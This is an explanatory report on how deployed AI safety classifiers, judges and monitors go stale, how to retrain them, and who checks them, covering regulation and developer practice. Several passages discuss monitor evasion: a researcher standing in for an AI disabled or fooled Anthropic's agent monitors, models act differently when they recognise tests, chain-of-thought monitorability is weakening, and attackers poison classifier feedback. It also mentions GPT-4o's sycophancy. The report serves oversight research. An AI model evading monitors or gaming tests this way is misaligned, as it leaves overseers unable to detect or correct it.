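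A developer can reduce the harm in the meantime by lowering the alarm threshold or sending more borderline cases to people. However, a lower threshold blocks more harmless users, and more human review takes up reviewers' time.

Slow releases can also disrupt a schedule. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining and release took 520 steps, but retraining was scheduled every 500. Only one cycle could run at a time, so the classifier missed every second planned refresh.

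### Errors that can wait for the next update

Whether 3,180 extra misses are tolerable depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the damage. The company can delete missed insults and apologize, but if one of the misses was a working recipe for a biological weapon, refreshing the classifier next month won't undo the damage.

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) makes this distinction precise. A situation is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. Developers then don't have to anticipate every change. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases eventually corrects it. The total harm is small because each bad decision does little harm.

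Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions before the system has learned from a given case, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to fall short of an ideal system by no more than about

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

With 100 times as many decisions, this limit is only ten times as high, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But the limit is useful only if $\rho k$, the most damage the system can do before an update, is small compared with everything at stake.

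Christiano's argument is about AI systems that make decisions, but it also applies to an overseer that people regularly retrain on correct labels. There, $\rho$ is the worst harm from one wrong verdict and $k$ reflects the period of exposure.

One weakness is that the argument assumes the training signal is right. An overseer often supplies that signal, and if the signal is stale, continual retraining will keep fitting the supervised model to an outdated standard. Someone therefore has to keep the overseer up to date too.

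The mathematics is also incomplete. The limit holds for a common training method when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. The losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly and considers the experiments so far consistent with that, but doesn't have a proof.

Christiano acknowledges that a disaster could also build up through a thousand small steps, none of which people understand. Retraining wouldn't prevent this, because reviewers who don't understand a harmful step can't label it correctly. The argument also assumes that an AI system can't corrupt its own training or take control before the next update.

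Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learning when some mistakes are permanent. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up the losses. A system with a 99.9% chance of getting through each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. They find that, in general, a learning system either keeps asking a human mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's behaviour is learnable in the ordinary sense, the system can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

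*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that when the loss is a chance of catastrophe, the total loss has to shrink towards zero. This is a much higher standard than Christiano's limit, which lets the total grow as long as the average shrinks. For an overseer of severe harms, the stricter standard suggests sending unfamiliar cases to people straight away instead of relying on the next refresh.

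Developers can also make the situation low-stakes by design. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI research agent that works in an isolated data centre for 12 hours at a time, then sends out a report. Its developers reset the data centre after each run. They also keep training the agent throughout deployment so that its error rate doesn't drift. Buhl and colleagues say this part of their argument fails in high-stakes settings, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument even in low-stakes ones.

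### How a refresh can make an overseer worse

An overseer that labels its own training data can pass its mistakes on to its successor. If a detector misses a new kind of attack, it labels the attack prompts harmless, and the next version learns to let them through with more confidence. This probably happened to Piet and colleagues' detector when it started with only a week of human labels. Testing each version on human-labelled cases can reveal the problem if those cases include the new attack.

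A series of refreshes can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a company accepts a new version of the overseer if it is at most one percentage point less accurate than the last. After ten refreshes, accuracy could have fallen from 95% to 85% without any version failing the test. The company can prevent this by also setting a minimum accuracy that doesn't change. Similarly, if the company resets a threshold so that the overseer always flags 1% of traffic, the number of alarms won't rise even if harm becomes twice as common.

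Feedback from live use may come from people who want the overseer to fail. Attackers can appeal when a classifier blocks them, and a careless reviewer may agree that the request was harmless. If a refresh uses 1,000 labelled cases, 50 of them harmful, and attackers get ten of those relabelled as harmless, only 1% of all the labels are wrong, but the classifier is trained on the wrong label for 20% of the harmful cases. Honest feedback can also mislead, as when users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

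Training on recent cases can make an overseer forget older ones. In Dasari's test on real loans, the classifier that learned from every case was 71.5% accurate without full retraining. Scheduled full retraining lowered its accuracy to 70.2% because each retraining used only a small set of recent loans. The loss was small, but a safety classifier that forgets an old attack could fail badly if the attack comes back. Keeping old cases in the training data, as Wolf and colleagues did with reward models, reduces this risk.

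Finally, a refresh can make it impossible to compare scores from before and after. At Netflix, the human raters and the judge follow the same guidelines, so revising the guidelines changes both at once. The raters and the judge may still agree with each other while passing a different set of explanations than before.

Suppose the share of explanations that pass falls from 75% to 70% in the week after a company revises its judge. If the old judge would have passed 74% of the new explanations, the revision accounts for four of the five percentage points. The company can measure this by running both versions on the same cases for a while.

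### When an overseer changes its own data

An overseer can also influence the data that developers use to refresh it. Attackers avoid whatever a classifier blocks, and users get used to the kind of reply a judge favours. Each refresh changes people's behaviour again, and that change may be the only reason the next refresh is needed.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when this process stabilizes. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge a customer more interest because it expects a default, and the extra cost makes a default more likely.

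Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the data that arise when the model is in use, and $\ell$ for the penalty on its errors. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model again. Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers. Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the least that the penalty curves upwards around its minimum. Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how quickly the penalty's slope can change as the parameters or data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

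$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

A judge with only one parameter shows how this works. Suppose it favours replies of $\theta$ words, and a chatbot learns to write replies of that length. Without any influence, reviewers would prefer 100 words on average, but they get used to what they see, so their average preference becomes $100+\varepsilon\theta$. With the penalty $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, where $z$ is a reviewer's preferred length, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Each refresh sets the judge to the reviewers' current average:

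$$\theta_{t+1}=100+\varepsilon\,\theta_t.$$

| Refreshes so far | Favoured length if $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Favoured length if $\varepsilon=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 220 |
| 2 | 175 | 364 |
| 3 | 188 | 537 |
| 4 | 194 | 744 |

With a sensitivity of 0.5, the favoured length settles at 200 words, and each refresh halves the remaining distance. With a sensitivity of 1.2, the favoured length keeps growing. Real reviewers would eventually lose patience, which would lower the sensitivity, but replies might be very long by then.

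The process can settle on a bad result. At 200 words, the judge matches the reviewers' average preference exactly, so checking its agreement with them would reveal no problem. But the replies are twice as long as the reviewers would have wanted without the chatbot's influence.

Retraining can also fail to settle. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so the retrained model alternates between two answers forever. Something similar could happen if attackers had two ways to disguise a request and always used the one that the latest classifier missed. Training the classifier on both disguises, instead of only the most recent one, would break that cycle.

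*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Most overseers are neural networks, which aren't strongly convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity, but under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model.

Retraining sometimes converges even when the theorem doesn't apply. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed details such as their number of credit lines to get better scores. They tested a gradual form of retraining that took one small step each round. None of the settings met its theoretical condition for convergence, but it still converged at low sensitivities, though it did not converge at high ones.

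In practice, some changes come from the overseer and others from outside. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a mixture, with a share $\alpha$ that the model can't influence. With a constant $\alpha$, the condition for keeping up becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Developers can use this to stabilize the process. In the example with a sensitivity of 1.2, suppose half the labels come from people who have never used the chatbot and still prefer 100 words. The average preference is then $100+0.6\,\theta$, and the favoured length settles at 250 words instead of growing without limit. That is still far from 100, so developers should also look at the two groups' labels separately.

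Lee and Zrnic show that retraining on the latest data keeps up well when outside conditions change slowly, but may do badly when they change quickly, because each new model fits conditions that have already passed.

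## Who checks deployed overseers, and how often?

Developers generally check their own overseers, at intervals they choose. Laws and official guidance mostly concern the AI system itself, and some of the main rules don't apply yet.

### Three separate duties

A company that uses a safety classifier to screen its chatbot's replies can monitor the chatbot by counting and investigating harmful replies. It can validate the classifier by having people label a sample of its verdicts. It can also require someone to approve any new version of the chatbot or the classifier before release.

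People often call all of this "monitoring", but a company can do one part well and neglect the others. Its staff might study the chatbot's harm statistics every morning, even though nobody has tested the classifier that produces them for a year. If the classifier has started to miss harmful content, the statistics will understate the harm.

| Rule or practice | Duty it mainly covers | What triggers a check | What the public can see |
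|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring the AI system | Nothing specific, since monitoring is continuous | Very little |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Re-approval | A change that the original assessment didn't cover | Basic registration details for some systems |
| US change control plans for medical devices | Re-approval | A change outside the agreed plan | A summary of the device |
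| US bank guidance | Monitoring and validating a bank's models | Depends on the risk | Nothing required |
| AI developers' safety frameworks | Monitoring and re-approval, sometimes validation | New models, capability thresholds or set dates | Reports, often redacted |

### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and biometrics. The provider has to follow a written plan. Regulators can ask to see the plan, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. Article 72 sets no date or method for validating an overseer, even one that produces the provider's performance data.

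Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, instead lists Article 72 as applying to those products since August 2026. The sources probably disagree because the delay covers the chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 72 is in a later chapter. But the delayed chapter also defines which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 seems to bind no one until that chapter applies.

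The original Act required the European Commission to produce a template for providers' monitoring plans, but under the proposal that Cooley (2025) described, providers would also no longer have to follow one. IPEX, a site for EU parliamentary documents, lists guidelines on post-market monitoring as still in preparation.

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A change in users or in the facts doesn't count, so a system can go stale without triggering a new assessment. The high-risk rules also generally don't apply to a system that a private company put on the market before the new dates, unless its design later changes significantly. An old system that nobody touches may therefore never come under Article 72, even though it is especially likely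 to go stale.

### US medical devices and banks

The maker of an AI medical device can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain a sepsis alarm on each year's patient records, if every new version passes the plan's tests.

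This makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. But the plans are optional, and they cover changes to the device, not changes in its patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, reports, however, that FDA frameworks increasingly emphasize both monitoring after deployment and controlled modification.

US bank regulators come closer to requiring checks on overseers, because their guidance covers models in general and an overseer can be a model. Their 2011 guidance asked banks to review each model at least once a year, but they replaced it on 17 April 2026. The cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) gives no interval and emphasizes tailoring the work to a bank's size, complexity and risks. The new guidance treats validation and monitoring as separate practices and calls for "effective independent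 challenge", according to a summary in regalert.today's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

However, the guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*). It therefore covers a conventional fraud classifier but apparently not a language model judge. The guidance also isn't binding. One of the regulators announced that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in regreport.info, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). Supervisors can still object if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law (KPMG, 2026), and they plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

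### Hospitals after launch

Hospitals have used predictive models for longer than most companies have used language model judges, but there is little evidence that hospitals keep checking their models. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

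Yesil doesn't name the review, so the figure is hard to check. The article's title also overstates the finding, because a hospital may have a procedure that its researchers didn't write about. Even if the 12 were a random sample and reported everything, finding none with formal oversight would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 22% of such projects having it.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a peer-reviewed review of reviews, says hospitals should not treat market approval as sufficient evidence that a system is safe in their own setting. It also lists basic open questions, such as which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a system when labels are late or scarce. A hospital following best practice would therefore have to choose many of its own alarm levels.

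Advice on updates is clearer. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals set validation criteria before each update, document who approved it and keep the ability to roll it back. It also warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or on one generation of equipment.

### What AI developers do

Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of their commitments are voluntary.

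Early frameworks combined event triggers with time intervals. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's thresholds that year were a fourfold increase or six months. These triggers were for testing the AI model, and a new content policy or a change in a rented judge would not set them off. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

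Test results can also trigger action. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after internal tests of the model's coding and cybersecurity abilities.

A company that sets its own triggers can also change them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the criticism that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

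Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers all three duties. It assesses the models, describes tests of the company's automated monitoring, and describes the review a model goes through before staff can use it. The report covers models up to 15 July.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

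A reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if the test would probably have given the same result when the risk was high. Suppose a company's methods return "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low risk" result then multiplies by 1.4 the odds that the risk is low. If the methods returned "low risk" in 10% of high-risk cases instead, the same result would multiply those odds by 9.5.

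METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, according to a METR progress report (2026). Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The test is unusually direct public evidence about a working overseer. METR still thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. That reasoning depends on models writing their plans down where a monitor can read them.

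### Oversight that a refresh can't restore

Models may not keep doing that. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. The report draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* finds that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on properties that could disappear, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to recognize tests. AISI identified more than twenty ways this could happen. Developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so they could lose some oversight without noticing. Experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will become the norm, and about whether monitoring actions alone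 would be enough.

Interviews are weak evidence about the future, but newer measurements agree with them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of models, some faster than expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models reason without writing their reasoning out and how well they control what they write. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they call both measures imperfect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood.

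Refreshing the overseer can fix ordinary staleness, but it can't reverse this loss. If a model stops writing down its plans, even the best monitor that anyone could train on its text gets worse ($R_t(h_t^*)$ rises, in the notation of the first section). Reviewers who only compare an old monitor with a retrained one might find no difference and conclude that all is well. They also need to measure how much the best available monitor can catch, and compare that with how much the best monitors caught on earlier models.

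### Review intervals and the pace of AI progress

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over $m$ months, they grow by a factor of

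$$2^{m/3.6}.$$

| Time between reviews | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

Outside reviews can take up a large part of such an interval. On 5 November, METR published its review of another section of Anthropic's report, on automated research. That was almost four months, or about one doubling, after the 15 July cut-off date.

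But an overseer's accuracy depends on how models' outputs differ from the ones it learned from, while time horizons measure what models can do. An overseer reviewed every six months therefore doesn't become three times less accurate between reviews. Among the overseers described earlier, judges lost only a few points of accuracy on much stronger models' answers, while a minor model update tripled one probe's false-positive rate.

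AI progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An overseer that judges life advice may therefore face slower change than one that monitors coding agents. Some causes of staleness, such as a new company policy, are unrelated to AI progress. If the overseer is a language model, its developer can also replace it with a better one.

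Longer time horizons still give developers some reason to review more often. An agent that works for a day leaves a much longer record than one that works for an hour, and a monitor tested only on short records may handle long ones badly. Even if the monitor's error rate stays the same, a more capable model can do more damage each time the monitor misses something.

### Fixed dates, event triggers and outside evaluators

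Fixed review dates help catch slow drift, which may never produce an obvious event. The Veterans Affairs department, for example, would not have seen a reason to re-examine its risk score in any single week. Most of the work in a review is labelling. A review that needs 1,000 labels at five minutes each takes about 83 hours of reviewers' time. Quarterly reviews would take about 330 hours a year, and weekly ones about 4,300, or roughly two full-time jobs.

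The main objection to reviewing overseers on fixed dates is that the dates aren't tied to the changes that matter. Suppose a company replaces its model every two months and reviews its overseer every six. Even if each review happens on the day of a release, the company will spend four of the six months running models that the review didn't cover.

Event triggers avoid this by requiring a check whenever the company updates the model, changes the judge or rewrites the policy. The company has to record these changes and sometimes delay a release until the tests are finished. Some tests take little effort, such as counting a probe's alarms on stored harmless prompts.

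But a trigger works only if someone notices the event and agrees that it counts. A provider may change a rented judge model without telling its customers, and a company may prefer to treat an awkward result as borderline. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Setting a maximum interval between reviews, as well as event triggers, would limit how long a missed event could go without review.

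Outside evaluators have less reason than internal ones to interpret results in the company's favour, and preparing for them can expose gaps in the company's own checks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR, found a set that its own search for security incidents had missed.

Outside evaluations take staff time and require access to company secrets, which also limits what evaluators can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's misalignment review, though it made no redactions. Under new terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff have nearly the same access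 as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto their reports.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this still isn't real oversight, because METR has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. More staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest could address part of this objection, but only a law or a binding contract could give an evaluator authority that the company can't revoke.

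Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that auditors have no agreed standard to check a company's claims against, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. This is a serious problem for monitors meant to catch rare and deliberate misbehaviour, but much less so for everyday overseers such as toxicity classifiers. For these classifiers, an outside evaluator could draw a random sample of recent verdicts, have independent reviewers label them and publish the error rate, without revealing anything that would help a competitor build a better model.
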